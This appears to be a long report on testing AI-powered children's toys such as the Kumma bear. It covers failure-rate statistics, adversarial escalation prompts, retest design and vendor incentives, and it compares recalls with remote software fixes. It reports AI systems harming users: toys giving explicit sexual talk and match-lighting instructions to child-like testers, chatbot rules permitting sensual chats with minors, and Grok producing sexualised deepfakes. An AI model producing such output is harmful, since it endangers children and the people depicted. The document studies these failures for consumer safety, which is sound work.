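| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

A toy that fails in one session out of 100 would pass a 30-session test about three times out of four. Testers need about 3,000 clean sessions to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.

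Even if only one session in 1,000 produces a bad answer, a toy that 10,000 children each use once a day will give a bad answer to ten of them every day on average, which adds up to 3,650 bad sessions a year. A child who plays every day for a year has a 31% chance of at least one. How much this matters depends on the answer. Telling ten children a day that the plastic bags are in a kitchen drawer is a much smaller problem than having an explicit conversation about sex with ten children a day.

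Three thousand ten-minute sessions would take 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person testing one toy. Seven toys would take more than a year and a half, and hour-long sessions would take six times as long. If the vendor changed the model halfway through, the testers would have to start again. The calculation also covers only the kinds of conversation that the testers had, so 3,000 runs of the same script would mostly provide information about that script.

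The vendor can do this much more easily. It can send thousands of typed questions straight to its own server overnight, with one language model writing the child's questions and another picking out suspicious replies for a person to read. But typed questions skip speech recognition, which is apparently where the BBC's bear went wrong. A sensible vendor would run the large test in text and a smaller one aloud, preferably with recordings of children's voices.

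Showing that a toy can fail takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. One explicit conversation proves that a toy can have one, even if every other session is clean, so PIRG's most serious findings are also its most reliable. But they don't establish how common the fault is. If testers find one bad session in 30, the true rate could reasonably be anything from about one in 1,200 to one in 6.

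The same arithmetic applies to retests, such as PIRG's second test of Kumma in December 2025. If the bear had previously given a bad answer half the time, it would pass five attempts in a row by luck only 3% of the time, so five passes would be good evidence of a repair. If it had given a bad answer one time in ten, it would pass even ten attempts in a row by luck 35% of the time. To judge a retest, a reader needs to know how often the toy failed before and how many times the testers tried again.

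### Whether a child would ever ask

A toy maker can object that no five-year-old talks to a toy the way PIRG's researchers did. In one conversation with Kumma, a researcher started with Peppa Pig, moved on to innocent date ideas and then brought up the word "kink". In another, the researcher raised several sexual topics and kept asking about them. If adults have to push this hard, the test may be a poor measure of the risk to children.

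Murray and colleagues concede that a child may be unlikely to use the word, but they make the stronger point that the bear may pick up an inappropriate word and escalate. Kumma explained the word, listed several examples and asked the user which would be the most fun to explore. A child who repeated one word from an older brother would not need an adult's knowledge or persistence, because the bear supplied the explanation and examples.

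This is a good reply to the claim that the fault doesn't matter. But it doesn't establish how often children would encounter the fault, and PIRG's tests can't establish that either.

The objection is much weaker for other questions. A young child might easily ask where the matches are, and most parents eventually have to explain how babies are made. The BBC asked the bear an ordinary question for a small child.

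Laboratories also go beyond typical play when they test physical toys. For children of 7 and under, US rules forbid sharp edges that a child could reach through normal use or "reasonably foreseeable damage", so testers drop and pull at toys. By the same reasoning, a talking toy should cope with a misheard word, a rude word from the playground or a child who asks the same thing eight times. The New York Times got dangerous advice out of a Curio toy with more aggressive prompting. A vendor probably shouldn't have to foresee such prompting from a child of 4, but perhaps should from a child of 11.

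Adult testers can also make the test too easy. They speak clearly and stop after an hour, while a child may talk to the same toy for months. Common Sense Media found that the toys struggled with different speech patterns, and the Miko 3 misheard its own name even from adults. A four-year-old's pronunciation could well produce strange answers that tests by adults would miss.

Vendors could answer much of the objection with their own data. Curio stores transcripts for 90 days so that parents can read them. With the parents' permission, researchers could count how often children raise each sensitive topic in a sample of transcripts, and combine that with the failure rate on each topic to estimate the risk in ordinary play. The drawback is privacy, since 42% of parents in Common Sense Media's poll wanted AI toys to save no data at all. But a company that thinks outside tests exaggerate the risk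 has better evidence than anyone else, and it could publish the totals without releasing any conversations.

### What a reproducible report should record

Murray and colleagues noted which language model Kumma was using when it gave particular answers. The explicit conversations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The detailed instructions for lighting a match, which began by saying that matches are for grown-ups, came after the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from a French company. Without the model names, a reader would blame OpenAI for both.

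Consumer Reports withdrew a 2007 test of infant car seats because its crash tests had run at much higher speeds than it intended, and an AI toy has many more settings than a crash test. Someone who wants to repeat a conversation test would need at least the following:

- the exact product, where and when the testers bought it, the version of its software and app, and the date of each session
- the language model if anyone can find it out, the age on the account, the parental controls, and anything the toy had stored from earlier chats
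- the full audio and transcript, including everything the tester said before the bad answer
- the number of attempts at each question, with the clean ones included
- who raised the topic first, and how many turns it took to get the bad answer
- the grading rules, and how often two people who graded the same replies separately came to the same result

Even with all this, a second team may not get the same sentence from the toy, but it should get a similar failure rate if the vendor hasn't changed anything. A large difference would suggest that the vendor has changed the software or that one of the teams made a mistake.

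If testers publish every question, the vendor can easily prepare for the retest. Testers could instead publish most of their questions and hold back a set of similar ones. If the toy passes on the published questions but fails on the others, the vendor has fixed its responses to the published questions without fixing the underlying problem. Another organisation could hold the unpublished set and run the retest.

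## What bad publicity costs a vendor

A careful, repeatable test makes a fault hard to deny, but a vendor may still decide that leaving the fault alone is cheaper than fixing it. The argument for bad publicity is that some buyers who hear about the fault will buy something else or nothing at all, and the vendor will lose more money than a fix would have cost. By the same argument, other vendors will notice and fix their own products before anyone tests them.

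Economists have measured parts of this argument for car seats, lead paint and workplace accidents. The effects were often large but depended heavily on how many news outlets carried the story and who could punish the company.

### The expected loss

Most vendors have to decide how much to spend on guardrails before anyone has tested their product. As with a promised repair, they can weigh the cost of the work against the expected loss from doing nothing:

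expected loss = chance that someone tests the product and finds the fault × chance that the press covers it × profit on the sales lost

The expected loss is the product of the three factors, so it is tiny if any of them is close to zero. The table applies the formula to a large toy brand and to an unbranded seller on an online marketplace. The figures are invented for illustration, but the brand's 30% loss is close to the fall in sales that economists measured for recalled types of toys in 2007.

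| | Large brand | Unbranded online seller |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from the toy | $10,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance that testers find the fault | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of press coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the year's profit lost | 30% | 20% |
| Expected loss | $1,200,000 | $50 |
| Cost of a fix | $300,000 | $10,000 |

The brand should clearly pay for the fix, and would still break even on it if testers had only a one in eight chance of finding the fault. The unbranded seller would be spending $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50. If testers find the fault, it loses only a fifth of its yearly profit, because it can list the same toy under a new name a couple of months later and few shoppers would connect the two. Even if testers were certain to find the fault, the seller's expected loss would be $5,000, half the price of the fix.

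Stopping the seller from relisting the toy would raise its loss from exposure to the full $50,000, but with a 1% chance of a test, the expected loss would still be only $250. The chance of a test would have to rise to 40% for the expected loss to match the cost of the fix. The seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 made up at most 14% of the AI toys on Amazon's US site.

The formula accounts only for the press and shoppers. It omits companies like OpenAI, whose suspension of FoloToy threatened all of Kumma's sales, including those to parents who had never heard of PIRG.

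### What a wrong rating did to car seat prices

It is hard to measure what a bad test result costs a vendor, because products that test badly often have flaws that buyers notice for themselves, so their sales might have fallen anyway. In January 2007 Consumer Reports accidentally published bad results that were wrong, which made it possible to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of real flaws.

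Consumer Reports wanted to know how infant car seats would do in crashes at the speeds the government uses to rate cars, 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side. The law only required the seats to protect a baby in a 30 mph frontal crash. The magazine announced that most of them failed at the higher speeds and that one threw a test dummy 30 feet across the laboratory. It thought only two of the 12 seats were worth buying, according to Claims Journal's *Even Consumer Reports Fallible As Retraction on Car Seats Shows* (2007).

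About 100 anxious parents contacted the federal road safety agency on the night the report came out. The agency bought 11 of the 12 seats, tested them as Consumer Reports had described, and got "very different results", its head, Nicole Nason, told KPBS (2007). An outside laboratory in Buffalo had run the side crashes at close to 70 mph, which gives a crash more than three times the energy of one at 38 mph. Consumer Reports withdrew the report two weeks after publishing it.

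The mistake created a natural experiment, which Uri Simonsohn of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011). He analysed 5,471 online auctions of car seats from before, during and after the two weeks when people believed the results. He looked at six models that the magazine had also ranked in 2005. Four had dropped in the new ranking and two had risen.

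A seat's average auction price fell by three percentage points for every place it lost in the ratings, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. Seats typically moved four places, which meant a 12% change in price. Because the new ratings were unrelated to what parents already believed about the seats, the report and the news about it almost certainly caused the change.

Prices returned to their old level almost as soon as Consumer Reports retracted the results. Only the price of an Evenflo seat, which had also failed the ordinary 30 mph test, stayed down, so buyers were apparently following the details and not just vaguely remembering that car seats had been in the news. Press coverage helped them, since Simonsohn counted 118 newspaper articles about the retraction and only 51 about the original findings.

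This is encouraging for a vendor that fixes its product. If buyers start buying a seat again within days when a source they trust tells them to, a good retest could bring back much of a toy maker's lost business. But parents would have to hear about the retest, and few newspapers will give a toy's repair twice as much space as its fault.

The 12% is harder to apply to AI toys because it is a change in auction prices, and a manufacturer that sells at a fixed price would notice lower demand mainly as unsold stock. Simonsohn also thinks no other single source in the US has as much influence as Consumer Reports, which had 6.3 million print and online readers at the time. Parents also care more about safety when they buy a car seat than when they buy almost anything else. But an explicit conversation about sex would probably hurt a toy's sales more than a drop from third place to seventh in a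 ranking.

The car seat makers suffered for a fault that most of their products didn't have. Bad publicity can hurt a vendor before anyone has checked the test. In this case, the check took two weeks and required a federal agency to run its own crash tests.

### Who lost sales after the 2007 toy recalls

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007. About half of the toy recalls were for lead, compared with 13% in the previous three years, and nearly all the recalled toys came from China. By October, 91% of American adults had heard about the recalls, according to a Harris poll. A third said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas, and 45% said they would avoid toys from China.

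In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) studied how recalls affected what people bought, using infant and preschool toy purchases recorded by a large panel of shoppers from 2005 to 2007. They focused on the last three months of each year, because about half of all toy sales come at Christmas, and compared each manufacturer's recalled types of toys with its other toys.

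Freedman and colleagues estimated in a 2009 working paper that sales of the recalled types of toy fell by about 30%. Most of the recalled toys were already off the market by the time of the recall, so the manufacturers mainly lost sales of similar toys in which nobody had found a fault.

News coverage seems to have made much of the difference. Recalls that got fewer than ten news stories in the following 30 days had no detectable effect on sales. When a recall got more than 100, sales fell by roughly 35%, or by about half if the problem was lead. But all of those recalls were Mattel's, so we can't separate the effect of heavy coverage from the effect of being Mattel. For an AI toy maker, the chance of press coverage in the formula should probably be the chance of a big national story, since eight short articles may hardly affect the vendor.

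Parents were fairly precise about what they avoided. After Mattel recalled some Dora the Explorer figures, its Christmas sales of Dora figures and playsets fell by 53%, but other companies sold over 40% more Dora products of other kinds. The results were different for Thomas the Tank Engine. The toy maker RC2 recalled 1.7 million wooden trains and accessories, and its sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%. Other companies' Thomas vehicles fell by 42.9%, although RC2's recall didn't cover them. Parents may have thought that all Thomas trains had the same paint, or they may just have been unable to tell one company's trains from another's. (These figures compare Christmas sales with sales at the start of the same year, to allow for toys that were already becoming more or less popular.)

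An AI toy is more like a Thomas train than a Dora umbrella. If parents can't find out which AI model a toy uses, they can't easily avoid toys with the same fault as Kumma without avoiding other AI toys too.

Mattel was the worst offender in 2007, with 12 recalls, but its sales of infant and preschool toys fell by only 18%, while the market as a whole fell by 25%. Mattel made so many kinds of toys that parents who avoided one of its products often bought another, perhaps without knowing who made it. RC2 depended heavily on toy vehicles, and its sales fell by more than the market's. By this logic, a small company that sells little except AI toys has more to fear from PIRG than a large one that sells a single AI toy alongside hundreds of other toys.

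Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys than in earlier years. If all of that was a response to the recalls, parents were punishing careful companies along with careless ones. This weakens a vendor's incentive to fix a fault, because it can lose sales even when testers name another company. The fix saves only the additional sales it would lose by being named itself. It isn't obvious that Mattel lost any more from its own recalls than it would have lost from other companies' recalls. But when the whole industry loses sales, careful companies have a good reason to want a law that binds the careless ones, and Congress passed a toy safety law in 2008.

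Freedman and colleagues are cautious about how much of the 25% fall the recalls caused. Book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by 43%, so shoppers had not cut back on everything. But Nintendo's Wii was only a year old, and some of the money may have gone to video games even without the recalls. Parents also bought fewer but more expensive toys, so revenue fell less than the number of toys sold.

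The promise to avoid toys from China did not increase the share of toys made elsewhere. That share ranged from 2.5% to 4.9% over the three years and was at the low end in 2007. Almost every infant toy on sale was Chinese, so parents could buy fewer toys but couldn't easily switch to a safer kind.

Investors reacted too, although it is difficult to link their reaction to particular recalls. Shares in toy companies with recalls fell by 25.6% between late May and the end of 2007, compared with 7.6% for toy companies without recalls. On the day of its second Thomas recall, RC2's shares did about 9% worse than expected, but they recovered some of that within about a week. Most other recalls had no clear effect on share prices on the day. Many AI toy makers are not publicly traded, so bad publicity cannot lower their share price.

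### Whether rivals take note

PIRG will never test most AI toys, so it matters a great deal whether vendors learn from what happens to other vendors. The best evidence that companies learn this way comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA names it in a press release. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers could hardly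 have aimed for a penalty just under it.

After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The effect weakened with distance but was still visible at 50 kilometres. Serious accidents also became less common. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of the agency said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

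The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that safety improved after OSHA press releases only where unions were strong. Johnson argues that workers used the bad news to demand safer conditions, and that unions made those demands hard to ignore. Without anyone to make demands, the same press release seems to have had no effect. Business customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavourings company a week after OSHA publicised violations there.

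Parents have no union, and an AI toy maker in Shenzhen may never see a local American newspaper. OSHA can also inspect the rival's factory soon afterward and fine it, while PIRG can only buy the rival's toy and write about it. The 73% figure is therefore far too optimistic for AI toys if only parents apply pressure. A retailer or model supplier that might drop the rival next is a closer match for the unions and Starbucks.

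In 2017, the Gender Shades study tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. It tried products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

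*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and a smaller company called Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
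| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM did so in 66 days. The researchers hadn't given the companies the test photographs, so the companies can't simply have trained their software on them.

Nobody knows what the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were in 2017, so those companies may also have been improving, from an even worse start. The study has no sales figures, and the buyers were mostly software developers, so lost sales may have had little to do with the improvement. IBM and Microsoft may have acted because they were embarrassed or worried about each other. Their engineers may also not have known about the fault and been glad to fix it, in which case the test worked by informing them rather than by putting pressure on them.

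A third test, in October 2019, makes it seem less likely that the whole industry was improving by itself. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly embarrassed, and its gap was down to half a percentage point. Clarifai, which no public test of this kind had named, had a gap of 19 points about 20 months after Gender Shades had made the problem famous. The photographs were different from the earlier ones, so Amazon's two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast between Amazon and Clarifai comes from a single test.

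The named companies also improved only on the tasks that outsiders had tested. When the researchers asked the same products to guess a person's age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points between their best and worst groups. A customer who had read that Microsoft fixed its bias problem would have been badly misled about age estimation.

Workplaces near a publicly shamed factory improved without being shamed themselves, while Clarifai apparently needed its own software to be tested. One reason may be that a factory manager knows the safety rules and can inspect the factory for violations. Clarifai would have had to build a balanced set of photographs to find the fault in its software. AI toy makers are in between, since they can easily ask their own toy where the knives are but may not think to test an hour-long conversation that starts with Peppa Pig.

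### Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's images

A parent who hears that a car seat is dangerous has a strong reason to avoid it. Customers of large AI companies often have less reason to avoid a dangerous product, because it is free or because it harms someone else.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta document that set out what Meta AI and the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram could say. The document allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's version of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

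Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had changed parts of it after Reuters raised concerns. The pressure from Washington came afterwards. On 15 August, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records for an investigation and complained that it had retracted the rules only after the public found out. Senator Edward Markey made a similar complaint in a separate letter.

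So no official had to order the first change. But the prospect of official attention probably played a part, because a company of Meta's size would expect letters from senators as soon as it saw Reuters's questions. Later changes are even harder to credit to the story, because the FTC began its inquiry into chatbots and children the following month, and Meta then had to consider both the press and a regulator.

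Meta's chatbots are free, so the formula's lost sales would have to come from advertisers or from users who gave up Facebook. Another Reuters story, quoted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that Meta projected ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, which implies total revenue of around $160 billion. If the chatbot story had cost Meta a thousandth of that (an invented share), the loss would have been $160 million, too small to stand out in its accounts but far more than it costs to delete a few paragraphs.

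Publicity should work best for easy changes like this. But deleting a rule doesn't necessarily change what a chatbot says to a child, and the story was about a leaked document, not a product test. To find out whether anything had improved, someone would have to talk to the chatbots from a child's account before and after the change. The leak did have one big advantage over a test, because it showed that the company had allowed flirtatious answers. A tester who gets such an answer can't tell whether the company allowed it or made a mistake.

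The other case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is unrelated to Curio's toy rocket of the same name. At the start of 2026, people were using it on Musk's social network, X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. X first responded with a statement in early January warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

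Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X that same month. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. xAI pledged to do better, but newspapers and Ofcom were pressing within days of each other, so there is no good way to tell which of them prompted the pledge. X had limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers three days before Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January. However, X may have seen the investigation coming, and paying subscribers could still make the images.

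xAI's pledge doesn't seem to have achieved much either. An investigation in June found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

Lost sales were unlikely to put much pressure on xAI. The request comes from a customer, but the person harmed is the woman in the photograph, who may have no subscription to cancel. Some customers may have left in disgust, but others wanted the feature that newspapers were criticizing and could learn from the coverage where to find it. If a real fix drove those customers away, xAI would have lost their revenue on top of the cost of the engineering work.

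People who wanted stronger safeguards therefore looked for an authority that could penalize vendors directly. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

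A regulator can also keep questioning a vendor after press coverage ends. When Ofcom published its latest update on the Grok investigation in October, it had just received X's first quarterly report on a separate problem, hate and terrorist content. X was reviewing complaints faster, but Ofcom still had doubts about how well it was removing illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. X's next report will be due in about three months.

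## What voluntary recalls and software fixes achieve

Bad publicity may persuade a vendor to act, but the vendor still has to decide what to do for people who already own the product. For ordinary toys in the US, vendors usually choose a voluntary recall. Vendors of AI toys have a cheaper option, because they can often change what a toy says without asking anyone to send it back.

### How a US recall comes about

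A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information that suggests a product breaks a safety rule or has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. This applies even if the product hasn't hurt anyone. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days, but the CPSC's advice is "when in doubt, report". Companies that fail to report risk civil or criminal penalties.

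An outside group's test could start a company's deadline for reporting a product hazard. The federal rules in *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) list complaints and engineering data among the information that may oblige a company to report. A toy maker that learns from PIRG that its battery cover falls off can't safely ignore it. It is much less clear that a company has to report an explicit conversation, because the duty mainly concerns injury and death.

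CPSC staff then assess the hazard. If a toy breaks a specific rule, such as the limit on lead, they can rely on that rule. Otherwise they have to gather evidence that a defect creates a substantial hazard. This generally makes the case more complex, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. A talking bear with poor guardrails would probably be one of these more complex cases. Confidentiality rules generally stop the CPSC from naming a product while it investigates, but PIRG can publish as soon as it trusts its results.

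If CPSC staff want a recall, they negotiate a corrective action plan with the company. The plan describes the hazard and its cause, how the company will tell the public, and whether it will repair, replace or refund the product. It also covers units still in warehouses and shops, and the steps to stop the fault from happening again. The company can state in the plan that it is not an admission that a hazard exists. The CPSC can reject a weak plan and start legal proceedings, but a plan it accepts has "no legally binding effect". The two sides have to sign a consent order to bind the company.

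The company then notifies owners. If it can contact all or nearly all buyers directly, the CPSC allows a less public announcement called a recall alert. Otherwise the company and the CPSC publish a press release and hope that journalists report it. In August 2026, for example, OKK Trading recalled about 25,200 light-up Easter headbands because children could easily reach the coin batteries. To claim a refund, owners email the company a photograph of the headband going into the trash, according to the CPSC's notice (2026).

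After that, the company reports every month on how many units it has corrected and any new incidents. CPSC's *Monthly Progress Report System* adds that inspectors visit shops to confirm that the product is gone, and sometimes watch the company destroy its stock. GAO found that only 61% of companies whose recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020 had filed their monthly reports more than three-quarters of the time.

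### When a company refuses

Almost all recalls are voluntary because forcing one is slow. The CPSC generally has to bring a case and win it, and a law firm quoted by Murray and colleagues counted only four administrative complaints in ten years. In 2021 the agency sued Amazon over nearly 400,000 hair dryers without shock protection, along with some carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear. It didn't reach a final decision on what Amazon had to do for customers until January 2025. Murray and colleagues report that Amazon sued the CPSC two months later.

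A company with an American office and a well-known brand also has good reasons to agree. It avoids the lawsuit, keeps some say over the remedy, and doesn't have to admit anything. An online seller in another country may have neither an American office nor a well-known brand, and so less reason to agree.

If such a seller refuses or never answers, the CPSC can issue a warning that names the product and tells people to stop using it. The agency issued three of these warnings in 2020 and 64 in 2024, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). It announced a record 422 recalls in 2025. Mays (2026) calculates in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. By that count, 119 possible recalls, or about 22%, never happened.

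Murray and colleagues found nine warnings about specific toys between January and October 2025, five of them over button batteries, which can cause severe internal burns if a child swallows one. One of the nine concerned Petgravity cat toys, which they included because children often play with their pets' toys. In the same months, companies agreed to only six recalls of toys with battery faults. The five battery warnings, nearly half of these cases, ended with no refund and no message from the seller.

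All nine toys in the warnings came from China and almost all were available only online, which may be why the sellers refused to cooperate. The CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, has complained that Chinese companies are "more often than not" unreachable, according to ITIF's *Strengthening Product Safety Enforcement on Chinese E-Commerce Platforms* (2025). Murray and colleagues suggest that sellers may still be adjusting to fairly new rules on batteries and magnets. That could explain why the sellers broke the rules, but it is a less likely reason for their refusal to cooperate.

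Feldman likes warnings because the CPSC can issue them quickly and use them to bargain for a stronger recall. But the CPSC can't bargain with a seller that never replies. It is then in much the same position as PIRG, since it can warn the public but has to rely on somebody else to stop the sales.

Even a company that has agreed to a recall may not carry it out. The National Association of Manufacturers' *CPSC Recalls Imported Mattresses Due to Fire Risk* describes a warning about Crayan mattresses, which violate federal fire rules. The Chinese company behind them had been uncooperative in carrying out a June 2025 recall.

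### How many products come back

In July 2017 the CPSC held a workshop on why so few people respond to recalls. Its staff had analysed 865 closed cases from 2013 to 2016. The table shows correction rates from the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) for units that consumers already owned.

| Recalls | Consumer correction rate |
|---|---|
| All products | about 6% |
| Products under $20 | 4% |
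| Products at $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Announced by press release | 6% |
| Buyers contacted directly | about 50% |

*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the agency's overall correction rate as 65%, which sounds much better but includes stock that manufacturers and shops still held. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 toys, of which 70,000 are still in warehouses and shops. If it corrects 90% of those and 6% of the 30,000 in people's homes, it has corrected 64,800 toys, or about 65%, but 28,200 of the toys in homes remain uncorrected.

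The 6% figure excludes recalls of products that broke a specific rule, such as toys with too much lead. It is more relevant to AI toys, whose conversations break no such rule. The data are also about ten years old. Response rates may have risen since, as more people shop online and leave an email address, but they would have to rise a great deal before most owners took part.

Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the firm Mintz Levin, told the workshop that the correction rate was "the wrong metric". He wanted the CPSC to count only products still in use, because many owners throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. His objection is fair, but even if half of the recalled toys were already in landfill, a 6% correction rate would mean that the company had corrected only 12% of those still in homes.

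A representative of the retailer Target proposed judging a recall by whether there were any further incidents. Nancy Cowles, who ran the advocacy group Kids In Danger, replied that some recalls begin before anyone is hurt, and that a child can die five or ten years later. Her group was founded after Danny Keysar died in a recalled portable crib. In three of the CPSC's cases, people died after the recall was announced. Kids In Danger's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) also points out that recalls with poor response tend to stay open longer. Many of them would therefore be missing from the data, so the true average response is probably even lower.

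Direct contact made by far the biggest difference, although the 50% may overstate its effect. Two of the recalls, each covering roughly 200,000 units, involved transmitters that people use to call for help in an emergency. The companies had their customers' contact details, and the customers had an unusually strong reason to respond.

Vendors of AI toys should find it easier to contact buyers directly than most toy makers do. Consumer Federation of America's *31st Annual Survey Finds Recalled Toys in Online Stores* (2016) explains that crib makers have to give buyers a way to register, but makers of cheaper toys don't. An AI toy often comes with an app and a parent's account, so the vendor could send a recall notice to the parent's phone the same day. A vendor that does this may also qualify for a recall alert without a press release. Walt Sanders, a consultant, told the workshop about a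 bike company that agreed to fix cracked $8,000 frames after the CPSC dropped the press release. The CPSC did so because the company could write to all 425 owners. This helped the owners, but it would do little to warn other vendors.

### Buying recalled toys

A recall also fails if people can still buy the product. US law bans anyone from selling a recalled toy, even second-hand, and PIRG has repeatedly tested whether sellers comply. In 2022 its staff bought and received more than 30 recalled toys from online retailers within a few weeks. In August 2025 they picked three toys recalled earlier that year and ordered all of them in less than half an hour.

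One of the three products was a Cra-Z-Art jewellery kit, which they found on eBay nearly five months after its recall and received in five days. The other two contained magnets that could come loose. If a child swallows several strong magnets, they can pull together inside the body and perforate the intestines.

PIRG chose toys that looked available, so its purchases don't measure the share of recalled toys still on sale. But the listings were easy to find. Murray and colleagues write that sellers hadn't disguised the names, and that some of the toys PIRG bought over time had been recalled months or even years earlier. In March 2025, one website was still emailing a PIRG employee about new listings for a stuffed animal from a 2022 recall of 600,000 units.

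The CPSC looks for these listings. By May 2026 it had sent online sellers at least 100,000 takedown notices, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026). But the agency can send a notice only after a listing is posted, and some of the toys may have sold by then.

### What Kumma's owners got

FoloToy's withdrawal of Kumma in November 2025 resembled a recall in some ways. The company stopped new sales for about a week, and PIRG retested the toy in December. This outside check was in one way better than an ordinary recall inspection, which mainly confirms that the product has left the shelves, because PIRG tested the repaired product.

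Other parts of a recall seem to have been missing. Harding mentions no refund or notice to owners in describing the withdrawal. FoloToy may have contacted its customers privately, but a parent following the news would have learned only that the bear had gone off sale and come back. FoloToy also published no plan committing it to a particular repair, and no monthly count of corrected bears.

Owners may still have received the fix without doing anything. Kumma's answers come from a server, so if FoloToy changed the instructions there, a bear from June would improve along with a bear from December. A tester could check this by retesting an old bear without changing its settings.

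Telling parents about a fault matters even when the fix works, because a child may already have had one of the bad conversations. A parent who knows about the fault can ask the child about it and move the matches. A silent fix prevents more of these conversations but gives parents no reason to check whether one has already happened.

### Why a partial remote fix can beat a recall

Suppose that 10,000 bears each give one harmful answer a month. A recall that removes 6% of the bears prevents 600 harmful answers a month. A remote fix that reaches every bear but stops only half of the harmful answers prevents 5,000. Whatever the number of bears, a fix that reaches all of them does better than a typical recall if it stops more than 6% of the harmful answers. To do better than a recall with direct contact, it would have to stop more than half.

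A remote fix also reaches people whom a recall notice would probably miss, such as someone who bought the bear second-hand. It costs the vendor much less than refunds, so a small company is more likely to agree to it. A vendor can also fix the software immediately and then offer refunds to parents who no longer trust the toy.

It is hard to know whether a software fix works. Throwing away a toy that contains lead removes the hazard from the home, but a vendor that sends out new software can truthfully report a correction rate of nearly 100% while the toy still does much of what it did before.

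### Tesla's Autopilot update

Carmakers already use remote fixes as the remedy in formal recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US, nearly all that it had sold there. The recall concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but needs an attentive driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for cars, had investigated crashes for more than two years and found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a remote update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. The update made alerts more prominent and could suspend a driver's use of automatic steering after repeated failures to pay attention.

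Consumer Reports tried the update and found that its testers could still use Autopilot after covering the driver-monitoring camera. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update and about the results of its own early tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it.

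NHTSA soon counted 20 crashes in updated cars. This number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because some people would crash even with a good system. A fair test would compare crashes per mile before and after the update, in similar driving conditions. NHTSA was well placed to find out whether the update worked, since it receives crash reports and can demand Tesla's records. PIRG can test FoloToy's bear by talking to it, but it can't make the company hand over a list of software changes or a count of complaints.

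The opt-in problem could easily arise with toys too, since fixing Kumma's default model would not protect families who had switched to a different model.

### Fixes that come undone

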